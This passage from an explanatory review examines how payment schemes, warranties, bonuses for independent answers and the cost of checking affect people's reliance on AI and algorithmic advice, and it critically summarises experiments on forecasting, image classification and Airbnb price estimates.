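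Ronayne and Sgroi's results are a counterexample. Their advisers also gained 25 cents each time people accepted the advice, but acceptance did not change. The adviser was an anonymous stranger who had already completed the task, and the instructions avoided words such as "advice" and "adviser". A gain of 25 cents for a stranger may be too small to make people feel obliged to accept the advice. That would also explain why aligned incentives can have a clear effect in one experiment and almost none in another.

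## Whether paying in advance would raise reliance on AI advice

Someone who wants people to make better use of AI systems might take the backpack experiment as a reason to charge them before they see the advice. No published study appears to have repeated that experiment with an AI adviser, so the case for charging rests on an analogy. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Committing money in advance made people use an expert's advice more, through some cause.
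2. That cause is also present when the adviser is an AI system.
3. People give good AI advice too little weight.
4. Paying in advance would therefore improve the decisions people make with AI advice.

The experiments with human advisers support the claim that payment can increase the use of advice, but they suggest different explanations. Gino's results point to sunk cost, while those of Sniezek and colleagues point to something more like an agreement between two people. Sunk cost applies most easily to AI systems, but it gives people no reason to rely more on good advice than on bad.

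### Which causes carry over

The sunk cost effect requires only that someone has spent money and doesn't want to waste it, so its influence depends on how they paid, not on whether the adviser is a person or an AI. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 200 questions. Each answer costs ten cents on average, but the next question costs nothing, and ignoring one answer wastes almost nothing. A subscriber who hates waste should ask more questions, not follow each answer more closely. A fee of $2 per answer is much closer to Gino's experiments, because someone who ignores the answer has wasted that $2. If an employer pays, the employee has lost nothing. The manager who signed the contract may feel the cost, but someone else usually reads the recommendations.

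Price can also be a sign of quality. AI companies often sell several tiers, and the more expensive ones usually give access to a stronger model or more computation, so customers may be right to trust them more. But price is an expertise cue about the adviser as a whole, so it cannot help customers identify which answers are wrong. Employees who know what the tool costs can also infer quality from its price, and they may take the purchase as a sign that someone has checked the tool.

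An obligation has to be owed to someone who benefits from it. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review, mentions the argument that an AI system cannot meet the conditions for moral agency or moral responsibility. If so, a user has nobody to keep an agreement with. But people's behaviour depends on whether they feel obliged, and the same review suggests that people may unconsciously apply the norms of human interaction to machines, which would explain why they find human-looking AI advisers more trustworthy. A chatbot with a name and a friendly manner might therefore make users feel somewhat obliged.

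The company behind the chatbot earns the same fee whether or not the customer follows the advice, unlike an adviser whose pay depends on the group's performance. Employees may feel a duty to the employer who bought the tool and expects them to use it, but that is pressure to comply, which would be just as strong if the tool were free.

The last cause is extra effort by the adviser. Payment does not make an AI model work harder, and it improves the advice only where it buys a stronger model or more computation. Heavier reliance would then be justified, but it would be equally justified for someone who got the same system free, so this is a reason to supply better systems rather than to charge for them.

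| Cause | Monthly subscription | Fee per answer | Fee paid by an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | More questions, little change in weight per answer | More weight on every answer, good or bad | No change for the employee |
| Price as a sign of quality | More weight on a dearer tier | More weight on dearer answers | More weight if the employee knows the price |
| Obligation to the recipient | Little change | Little change | Perhaps more weight, out of duty to the employer |
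| Better advice | More weight if the tier has a stronger model | More weight if the fee buys more computation | More weight if the contract buys a stronger model |

The analogy is therefore strongest when users personally pay a fee for each answer, but chatbots are usually free, sold by subscription or supplied at work.

### When algorithmic advice stops being free

Most experiments on algorithmic advice cannot test these predictions because their participants pay nothing for it. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 84 experiments on algorithm aversion (people's reluctance to use algorithms), all of which used free advice.

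An exception is an online game with 449 players, reported in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021). Each player managed a lemonade stand for 14 simulated days, using a weather forecast to decide how many cups to make. From the third day, players could replace their own number with an adviser's. The researchers described the adviser as a human expert to some players and as an algorithm to others, but the advice was equally good for everyone.

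About 60% of players took the advice on the first day they could, and 85.5% did so four days later, after a run of perfect recommendations. Then the adviser recommended ten cups on a day with no demand, and the figure fell to 61%. It recovered and reached 94% once players could let the adviser decide automatically. The researchers then announced that players would have to pay for the advice. Only 77% still wanted it, even though they could name their own price in coins worth two cents each.

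No group had free advice throughout, so we can't tell how much of the drop in take-up the price caused. If a fee did reduce take-up from 94% to 77%, the remaining users would have to give the advice 22% more weight to keep the average weight across all participants unchanged. Higher stakes might not restore take-up. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers.

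Players also valued equally good advice differently depending on how it was described. They offered an average of 1.0 coin for an unexplained algorithm and 1.8 coins for one with a short phrase about its data or accuracy. Once the advice had a price, 79% still wanted the unexplained algorithm and 63% the human expert, but offers for the human expert were slightly higher. The difference in offers disappeared after adjustment for players' characteristics.

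### Paying more for worse forecasts

Hanaki and colleagues studied how much people would pay for advice and how they then used it. In their first experiment, 311 students in Osaka looked at graphs of a year's prices for unnamed American shares and forecast each share's price 30 days ahead. After ten forecasts, they could buy advice and forecast the same ten prices again. One group could buy an algorithm's forecasts, another the average forecasts of 198 certified financial analysts, and a third the average forecasts of 233 students from the same university.

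The researchers used a standard procedure for measuring how much a person values something. Participants stated the highest price they would pay for the advice, from 0 to 10 points. For each graph, the computer then drew a random price. Participants whose limit was at least that high bought the advice at the drawn price, and the others got no advice and paid nothing. Because the limit determined whether participants bought the advice but not what they paid, they did best to state it honestly. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error reduced that by one.

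| Source of advice | Mean price limit | Mean weight of purchased advice | Points gained on graphs with advice | Gain or loss after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.0 | about 0.8 | 0.07 | −3.08 |
| Financial analysts | 4.2 | about 0.8 | 0.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.0 | 0.57 | 1.21 | −1.43 |

Participants offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts, which helped them least. The difference between the limits for the algorithm and the analysts was only marginally significant, but both groups clearly valued their advice above the students'. People in the algorithm group improved their second forecast by 0.50 points on graphs where they bought nothing, more than they did with the algorithm's help. Buyers paid about 3.1 points for either the algorithm's or the analysts' forecasts (the second-to-last column minus the last). Since the prices were similar, buyers of the algorithm's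 forecasts lost more because the advice was worse.

A point was worth only six yen, so a limit of five points came to about 20 US cents. Participants had also been given the points they spent on advice, and people may spend a gift more freely than their own money. A second experiment therefore made 201 students earn their points first. For each of 20 graphs, they made a first forecast, stated a new limit and afterwards saw how accurate the advice had been, whether or not they had bought it. Participants who read the same descriptions as before set lower opening limits than in the first experiment, at 3.0 points for the algorithm and 3.8 for the analysts. Removing the detailed descriptions made no significant difference, which suggests that impressive wording had not caused the high limits in the first experiment.

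People still paid too much. They raised their limits for the algorithm when its advice had improved their accuracy, but gave little weight to whether the improvement had covered the cost. Their own forecasts also got better with practice. In the algorithm groups, first forecasts earned an average of 12.7 points in the first ten rounds and 14.5 in the last ten, when the purchased advice no longer produced a detectable improvement. A drawback of any long commitment made in advance is that the advice can lose its value as the customer learns.

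Other work from the same university found a similar preference with a different task. Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, asked people to estimate how much of a news article an AI system had written. Participants offered more for help from a detector based on ChatGPT than for working with another participant, although the detector was no more helpful overall. Human partners helped more on articles by the more advanced of two text generators. After seeing feedback on their results, participants were more likely to raise their offers for the detector than for a partner.

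### Whether a higher price leads to heavier use

If people who offered more for advice also followed it more, that would be some evidence for the analogy. In the first experiment by Hanaki and colleagues, they did not follow it more, regardless of its source. In the second, each extra point people were willing to pay was associated with about 0.03 more weight on the algorithm's advice, or 0.06 after adjustment for confidence and past results. There was no such relationship for the analysts' advice.

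Even the positive result is little evidence about the effect of paying. Someone who thinks highly of an algorithm will offer more for it and follow it more closely, even if paying has no effect. Neither experiment included a group that received the advice free. The weight of 0.8 is high by laboratory standards, but the forecasts were difficult and only people willing to pay the drawn price received the advice.

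The random prices make it possible to avoid this problem. Suppose two people both set a limit of six points, and one buys the advice for one point while the other buys it for five. They valued the advice equally beforehand, and the random price gave them no information about its quality. If the person who paid five points moves further towards the advice, the higher payment is the likely cause. The published regressions relate the weight people gave the advice to their price limit, but leave out the price they paid. A reanalysis comparing buyers with the same limit would be the easiest available way to test for a sunk-cost effect with an algorithmic adviser.

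### An adviser with nothing to gain

Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, found that people were more willing to delegate investment decisions to an algorithm than to a paid professional. This counts against the idea that people use paid advice because they expect a paid adviser to take more care, since an algorithm earns nothing. The researchers asked 550 members of the Swedish public to make 25 investment decisions, then offered to replace these with decisions from one of three sources, depending on the participant's group: an investment algorithm, a finance professional whose pay rose with the client's returns, or a professional paid a flat 200 kronor (about $22).

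People delegated decisions most often to the algorithm, then to the professional with aligned pay, and least often to the professional with flat pay. Aligned pay therefore made professionals more attractive, but people chose the algorithm without that incentive. Perhaps they worry about a professional's motives and see no such risk in an algorithm. Higher trust was associated with more delegation for every type of agent, most strongly for the algorithm.

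Among clients who delegated, willingness to pay was the same for all three. This comparison includes only people who had chosen to delegate, so the three groups may already have differed. Delegating also differs from taking advice, because these clients gave up their decisions without seeing a recommendation they could accept or reject.

### A provider that pays for its mistakes

The closest equivalent to aligned incentives for an AI adviser is a provider that bears the cost of wrong answers, either through a warranty or through legal liability. This gives the company a reason to improve the system before selling it. It could also give customers better grounds for trust, because a warranty costs the seller more if the product is bad.

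Suppose a provider charges $2 an answer and pays $20 for each wrong one. If 5% of its answers are wrong, it expects to pay out $1 per answer and makes a profit. If 30% are wrong, it expects to pay out $6 and loses money. Only an accurate provider can afford the offer, so the warranty is evidence of accuracy that customers can't get from the price alone. The evidence is weaker if the terms exclude most errors, or if customers rarely claim or cannot prove that an answer was wrong. A warranty also makes little sense for advice with no agreed right answer, such as whether to leave a job.

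But compensation changes what the decider stands to lose. Suppose a wrong decision costs someone $100, and the provider refunds $50 if the error came from following its advice. A person with a 70% chance of being right alone expects to lose $30. If they follow an AI system with only a 45% chance of being right, they expect to lose 55% of $50, or $27.50. They save money by taking advice that is worse than their own judgement, so the warranty produces overreliance without any mistake on their part. The effect may be even stronger for people who tend to shift blame onto others, since Holzmeister and colleagues found that such people delegated more.

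A provider could avoid some of this by guaranteeing only the answers it considers reliable. The guarantee would then be a case-level cue, meaning information about a single recommendation, and customers could follow the guaranteed answers and examine the rest. Unlike a subscription or a general warranty, this would help them tell good advice from bad.

Feeling obliged to the provider is unlikely to make customers rely on its advice much more, because a provider with a warranty loses money only when the customer follows bad advice. A customer who cared about the provider's finances would have a reason to check its answers rather than accept more of them.

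### When heavier reliance is an improvement

Even if paying in advance made people rely more on AI advice, it would improve their decisions only where they had relied on it too little. The earlier formulas show that, when the two sets of errors are independent and unbiased, the avoidable part of the final error variance grows with the square of the distance between the weight a person gives the advice and the best weight. A payment that raises the weight therefore helps only if the new weight is closer to the best weight than the old one was.

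The table applies this to an increase of 0.13, the more cautious estimate from Gino's experiments. The last column shows how large the AI's error variance can be, as a multiple of the decider's, before the extra weight stops improving the final estimate.

| Weight without payment | Weight with payment | Largest AI error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.15 times the decider's |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.50 times |
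| 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.16 times |

Payment helps someone who starts by giving the AI's advice a weight of 0.4, even if the AI is slightly less accurate than they are. Hanaki's first group gave the algorithm a weight of 0.8. Payment helps someone who starts at that weight only if their own error variance is more than six times the AI's.

The premise that people give good AI advice too little weight holds for only some people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed the same kind of numerical advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. But general practitioners gave a cancer-risk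 algorithm a weight of 0.54, so professional experience does not always lead to very low weights. People can also respond to AI advice when they should not. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that this suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong.

A fee that users pay themselves would tend to influence the wrong group. Experienced professionals are the most likely to benefit from relying more on the advice, but their employers usually pay for their tools, so sunk cost does not encourage them to do so. People who pay for AI advice themselves have already shown that they value it, and in the Osaka experiments they valued it too highly.

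### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would vary whether the adviser is a human or an AI system, whether people pay before or after using the advice, and whether the advice is good or bad. Participants would answer 20 numerical questions alone, see an adviser's answer to each, and answer again, earning money for accuracy. Half would have an adviser with a strong record, and the other half would have an adviser with a weak one. Participants would know which kind they had, as the deciders in the backpack experiment did.

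The researchers should collect all the advice beforehand, so that payment could not improve it. For both the strong and the weak advisers, they could select questions that a person and an AI system had answered almost identically. The human and AI groups would then see equally accurate advice, and every participant would receive a truthful description of its source.

Everyone would pay the same fee out of a starting bonus, either to the human adviser or to the AI provider. A fixed fee prevents keen participants from choosing to pay when others don't, or from revealing their opinion through the amount. The groups that pay afterwards should learn about the fee only once their answers are final, because a fee they expect may feel like money already spent.

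If sunk cost drives the effect, paying first will add about the same weight to advice from humans and AI systems, whether strong or weak. If obligation drives it, the increase will be larger for human advisers. If people respond to AI systems as deciders responded to human advisers in 2004, the increase will appear with the strong system but not the weak one, and only that result would justify charging in advance to improve decisions. The original deciders chose how much to commit, so a fixed fee might have no effect. If it has none, the researchers should test a version in which participants set the amount.

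Strong advisers are sometimes wrong and weak ones are sometimes right, so within each group the researchers could compare how much weight people gave to answers that would have improved their first estimate and to answers that would have made it worse. If payment raised both weights equally, it would have made people rely more on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

Such a study would need to be large. If people's average weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 at the usual 5% level, they would need about 170 people to compare payment before with payment after. They would need about 670 to test whether the effect of timing differs by 0.13 between human and AI advisers, and about 2,700 to test whether that difference depends on the quality of the adviser.

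## The cost of checking and bonuses for independent answers

An advance payment gives people no reason to check whether a particular answer is right. They may accept a doubtful answer because the reward for finding a better one isn't worth the time and attention it would take. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) model overreliance this way and test whether a bonus for reaching the right answer independently reduces it.

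### When accepting a worse answer pays

The model extends one from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). The decider sees an AI system's answer and knows how likely it is to be right. They can accept it or solve the case alone. A right decision earns a reward γ and a wrong one incurs a penalty β, whether the answer came from the AI or the decider. Solving the case alone also takes effort, expressed in money as λ.

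On average, accepting the AI's answer is worth:

P(AI right) × γ − P(AI wrong) × β = P(AI right) × (γ + β) − β

Solving the case alone is worth the same expression with the person's own accuracy, minus the effort:

P(human right) × (γ + β) − β − λ

The penalty β appears at the end of both and cancels out. Dividing what remains by (γ + β) gives the rule for a decider who wants the highest average payoff:

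accept if P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − λ / (γ + β)

The last term is the amount of accuracy a person will give up to avoid the effort of solving a case. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, solving a case takes 4 cents' worth of effort, and the person is right 80% of the time. Solving alone earns 6 cents on average, or 2 cents after subtracting the effort. Accepting the answers of an AI that is right 60% of the time also earns 2 cents on average, with no effort, so the person accepts the AI's answers if it is right at least 60% of the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accepting its answers doubles the person's payoff to 4 cents but lowers their accuracy from 80% to 70%.

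As with a provider's refund for wrong answers, the person relies too much on the AI without making any error of reasoning. They know both probabilities and choose the option that pays more, so teaching them about the AI's weaknesses would change nothing. Higher stakes would reduce the overreliance. If the reward and penalty are both $1, the same 4 cents of effort lowers the threshold only to 78%.

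The person's choice is a problem when a mistake harms a patient, a customer or an employer far more than it harms the person deciding. But if a right decision really is worth only 20 cents more than a wrong one, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is worth 2 cents, and spending 4 cents of effort on it would be wasteful.

### What the bonus should be

Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ for each right answer that the decider reaches alone. The rule becomes:

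accept if P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) + (θ × P(human right) − λ) / (γ + β)

The gap disappears when the bonus θ equals λ / P(human right), which is 5 cents in the example. The person collects the bonus in 80% of cases, so on average it covers the 4 cents of effort. Someone who is right only half the time would need a bonus of 8 cents.

A bonus that removes the whole gap can be too large, because it leads people to solve cases themselves when they are barely more accurate than the AI. If a right decision is worth $2 more to the employer than a wrong one, the sensible threshold is 78%, which requires a bonus of 4.5 cents.

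The formula also assumes that people who decline the AI's answer then work out their own. Someone who has already seen the answer could decline it, type it in and collect the bonus whenever it is right. That person is choosing between thinking and copying, and both can earn the bonus. Thinking is then worthwhile only if the AI's accuracy is below P(human right) − λ / (γ + β + θ). With a 5-cent bonus, this threshold is 64%, hardly better than the 60% without one.

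### Three ways to pay for thirty images

To test the bonus, Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people in the United States through the online research platform Prolific. Each had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, shown in one of four bands from very low to very high. They then either accepted the answer or moved to a second screen, which no longer showed it, to choose their own.

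The researchers chose ten images on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which people did better. They had earlier labels from six people per image and knew whether the AI was right. The AI was right on about half of the images overall.

Each group of 60 people had a different pay scheme, and every scheme paid at most £1.80 on top of a fixed £1. One group earned 6p for every right answer. Another earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p for a right answer entered independently. The last group also earned 3p, but its bonus was 6p and applied only to the 15 images on which the AI's confidence was below 50%. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, but time was limited, so effort spent on one image left less time for the next.

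| Result | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Bonus only at low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Overreliance: AI accepted where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| AI accepted where it does better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

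Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer much less often. Across all images, the reported acceptance rate fell from 50.5% without a bonus to 13.0% with the fixed bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. These averages exaggerate the fall, because the analysis gave extra weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted. Averaging the results for the three kinds of image gives acceptance rates of 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

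The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one percentage point, which was highly significant (t = 5.04) but an effect of only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, an effect of that size normally gives a t-value of about 0.5, and the usual threshold for significance is about 2. A t-value of 5.04 would require more than 6,000 people per group, so the analysis may have treated its statistical weights as additional participants. By the same calculation, the 7.4-point gain on images where people do better has a t-value of about 1.4, so it could also be due to chance. The fall in overreliance from 22.1% to 13.1% is more credible, with a t-value of about 2.4.

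People offered the targeted bonus also completed fewer images. Multiplying their accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the fixed one. They also reported a higher mental load, which statistically accounted for about a quarter of the shortfall in completed images. An employer who cares about the volume of correct work might therefore prefer not to offer the targeted bonus, while one for whom each error is expensive might accept the slower pace.

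### Why the fixed bonus invited gaming

When the AI was very confident, it was right about 87.5% of the time. Under the fixed scheme, accepting such an answer earned 2.6p on average, while declining it and entering the same answer earned 5.3p. Participants noticed this difference, and one explained that they would solve an image themselves to get the bonus even if the AI's recommendation was correct.

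The fixed bonus gave someone willing to copy no additional reason to think, because a right answer entered independently earned 6p in total, the same as any right answer in the group without a bonus. The targeted scheme removed the reward for copying confident answers and raised the total for a right independent answer to 9p on the images where the AI was often wrong. If the AI has a 37.5% chance of being right on such an image and the person has a 60% chance, thinking instead of copying is worth an extra 1.4p under the fixed scheme and 2.0p under the targeted one.

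Independent answers matched the AI's 17% of the time without a bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 45% with the fixed one. Some of these matches must be honest, although Holstein and colleagues treat them as gaming. The AI was right on half of the images, so people who solve more of them correctly on their own will agree with it more often.

Better evidence comes from the ten images on which the AI did better than people. If the AI was right on all ten, as the selection method implies, the published averages show that people who declined its answer were right about 30% of the time without a bonus and 77% with the fixed bonus. People could hardly have become that good at images on which most of the earlier labellers had disagreed. Without a bonus, they mostly declined answers they doubted, and with one they also declined answers they believed. Much of the apparent fall in reliance therefore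 came from people pressing a different button to give the same answer as the AI.

On the ten images where people do better than the AI, participants with the fixed bonus declined the AI's answer more often than those without a bonus, but were right less often when they did (about 57% against 64%). Those with the targeted bonus were right about 66% of the time when they declined it. Both bonuses thus seem to have led people to answer independently more often, but only the fixed bonus seems to have made those answers less accurate.

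Judged by acceptance rates, neither bonus made people better at telling when to rely on the AI. Without a bonus, they accepted its answer 51 percentage points more often in cases where it outperformed them than in cases where they outperformed it. The difference shrank to 39 points with the targeted bonus and 14 with the fixed one. Participants could already see from the confidence bands which answers to doubt, and the bonuses mostly made them decline more answers of every kind.

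The fixed bonus was probably also too large. The researchers set it by assuming that solving an image takes 20 seconds, so a person could solve only 15 in the time allowed. However, people with the fixed bonus completed almost 27 images, at about 11 seconds each, while declining most of the AI's answers. Copying explains some of this speed, but the speed still suggests that λ was lower than expected. An employer would have the same difficulty setting a bonus, because effort differs between people and between cases, and nobody can observe it directly.

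### Deciders who misjudge the AI or themselves

In the model, people know how accurate they and the AI are. If the person in the earlier example overestimates the AI's accuracy by 15 percentage points, they will accept its answers when it is right only 45% of the time. With a bonus of 5 cents, they would still accept its answers once it is right 65% of the time.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models such misjudgements mathematically, with workers who divide limited effort among projects. When workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI lets them spend less effort on each project and complete more good work in total. When they overestimate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI lowers the total. Workers who underestimate the AI still benefit from improvements, but more slowly. Correcting their underestimate does not always benefit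 the employer, because it leads them to take extra care, which can make up for weak incentives.

Experience may not correct these beliefs. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards still believed the tools had saved them time.

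People also reject AI advice that they should accept under the model. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on people's concern for their image, reports that the treatment made participants follow AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. Participants knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, and the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. Saving effort cannot explain this, since these people did extra work for a worse result. They must have gained something from deciding for themselves, which the model could represent only as a negative λ. A bonus for independent answers would lead such people to make worse decisions.

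A targeted bonus also needs confidence scores that match how often the AI is right. Holstein and colleagues used separate images to adjust their system's scores before the experiment. If a system is often confident and wrong, a bonus that depends on its confidence will direct effort away from the errors people need to catch.

Bansal and colleagues explain why a system's confidence can matter more than its overall accuracy. If people solve every low-confidence case themselves, the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't matter. A less accurate system could therefore be the better adviser if it were reliably right on more of the cases people leave to it. Their attempts to train such systems had mixed results. On hospital data used to predict deaths, the expected payoff rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but the payoff calculated from actual outcomes fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The simulations assumed that users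 would accept the AI's answer only when its confidence was above a threshold, so they do not show how real users would respond.

### When checking is easier than solving

Many people check an AI's answer rather than accept it outright or start again, and checking can be much easier than solving. Suppose the person in the example can find out for 1 cent whether the AI is right, and solves the case alone only if it is wrong. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, this earns 6.6 cents on average, compared with 4 cents for accepting every answer and 2 cents for solving every case. Accuracy rises to 94%, higher than either the person or the AI achieves alone.

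*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether making AI answers easier to check reduces overreliance. In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's proposed route was highlighted on the maze. A written list of turns did not help, presumably because following it took almost as much work as solving the maze. Highlighting made no detectable difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit with little effort. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as the model predicts.

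In one version of the maze task, the AI's route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Average overreliance among the 15 people who saw this version was zero. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people do not follow an AI they can see is wrong. Mazes are an unusually favourable case because crossing a wall proves the route wrong, while a summary of a medical history or a forecast of next year's sales contains no such proof.

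More information can also make checking harder. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants who had a long record of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had large effects.

A reviewer can save effort by checking only some answers, but needs a basis for choosing them. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI tools in regulated firms, calculates that reviewers must check all of a tool's output if it gives no signal of confidence. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence reduced the share needing review to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also verify its own work reduced the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long and exceeded the error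 limit.

Ordinary users describe similar trade-offs. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Those who didn't check said the task was unimportant, they trusted the system, or checking would use up the time they were trying to save. In the model, these reasons correspond to a low γ + β, a high P(AI right) and a high λ. But these are self-reports, which may make people seem more careful than they are. About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Checking only in those cases would miss a plausible error on an unfamiliar subject.

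### Paying people to catch rare errors

As an AI system improves, checking it becomes less worthwhile for the person doing it. In the example, a check that costs 1 cent and never misses an error pays for itself only if the AI is wrong more than about 8% of the time. Below that rate, the person does better to accept all of the AI's answers unchecked, even if the remaining errors are very costly to someone else.

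Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the employer's version of this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A firm may then rationally delay adopting a better system, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Oversight is cheaper when people can predict which tasks the AI will get wrong, and the targeted bonus relies on the same principle.

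Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version for employers who cannot observe effort. For example, suppose checking an AI's answer costs a worker 4 cents, and a worker who checks always corrects an error. The check improves the final answer only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reward of 20 cents per right answer is enough to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, the reward must be $4, and at 0.1% it must be $40, paid on almost every case. Even with more complicated rules, such as spot checks or bonuses for overall accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as the error rate falls toward zero.

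The proof assumes that payments are never negative. An employer could instead fine the worker $40 for each missed error. A careful worker would lose nothing, but few people would check answers for a few cents each on those terms. Professionals face a similar penalty through legal liability. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), liability and insurance rules change how much it is worth spending on verification.

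Yin and colleagues propose that the employer replace a small share of the AI's answers with wrong ones and pay workers a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and each correction earns 80 cents, checking earns the worker an average of 4 cents per case, enough to make checking worthwhile. This average stays the same even if the AI's own errors become rarer. Copying a planted error earns nothing, so the scheme closes the loophole in the fixed bonus without anyone having to observe who worked independently.

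The employer needs some cases with known answers, and the planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, or workers may learn to recognise them and accept everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that people have already corrected, which look natural but may be scarce. Their model also assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. In practice, people sometimes override good advice, and a worker who expects planted errors has more reason to distrust a correct answer that looks odd.

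## Experiments that pay people for correct decisions with AI advice

Some incentive schemes pay people to check an AI system's work, using planted errors or bonuses for independent answers. Paying people for correct decisions is simpler, because it leaves them to work out when to follow the AI. In experiments with apartment prices, logic puzzles, film trivia and hotel reviews, this kind of pay sometimes made people rely on the advice more and sometimes less.

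### An old worry about trying too hard

Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues report in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI* that two earlier studies found financial incentives undermined the benefits of using an algorithm. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) studied what influences people's use of a decision rule in a task involving chance, and Ashton (1990) studied incentives and other pressures in accounting decisions. Incentives seemed to encourage people to put in unproductive effort instead of relying on the algorithm.

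As in the earlier example of an AI that is right 80% of the time, people who override a better adviser at random become less accurate. A bonus gives them a reason to look harder for exceptions to the rule, but if they cannot predict when the rule will fail, they make more mistakes by overriding it more often.

### The price of a night in Vienna

Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, tested the worry on a much larger scale. Their 1,489 participants, about 25 years old on average, estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna, using a photograph, a description, review scores and a map for each. About two-thirds then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Some participants earned a fixed amount, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament.

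Both kinds of incentive increased reliance. Among people who saw a plain description of the algorithm, those paid for their own accuracy gave its advice 0.14 more weight on the first apartment than those on fixed pay, and 0.09 more on the later ones. The tournament raised the weight by 0.06 to 0.07 from the second apartment on. Its estimated effect on the first apartment, 0.045, was not statistically significant. A tournament may give people some reason to depart from advice their competitors also see, because copying it can't put them ahead of others who copy it.

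Participants were right to give the algorithm more weight. In a regression predicting true prices from both estimates, the algorithm's estimate had a coefficient of 0.85 and the participant's first estimate had a coefficient of 0.05, so participants would have done best to adopt the algorithm's price almost completely.

The old worry was partly right. Individual performance pay made people with advice spend about seven seconds longer on each apartment, nearly all of it on their first estimate, before the advice appeared. Among people who read the plain description, pay did not make the first estimates measurably more accurate. Among those whose description mentioned human experts, pay reduced the average error of the first estimates by about 2.8 points. Pay therefore produced some unproductive effort, but it did not replace the advice.

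The evidence that pay improved the final estimates is weak. Individual performance pay had no detectable effect on accuracy at any stage. The tournament reduced the average error by about 4 points on apartments two to five, but had no detectable effect on the last five. The algorithm's advice reduced the error far more, by about 18 points on the first apartment and 23 to 25 on the later ones. An early summary of the study claimed that pay improved performance with and without advice, but in the published abstract Greiner and colleagues mention only that pay increased effort and reliance.

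The researchers suspected that differences between people had hidden a small benefit, so they recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in a group had given the advice that group's average weight. In this simulation, individual performance pay reduced the error by about 1.5 points, while the tournament still had no detectable effect. The extra weight given to the advice could therefore have helped, but in the actual experiment it varied from person to person.

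### Adding five experts to the description

The experiment also varied the description of the algorithm. Some participants read that it was a "human-centered AI" that combined a model trained on Vienna listings with the expertise of five people who knew the city's property market. This expertise cue did not help participants decide which of the ten estimates to trust.

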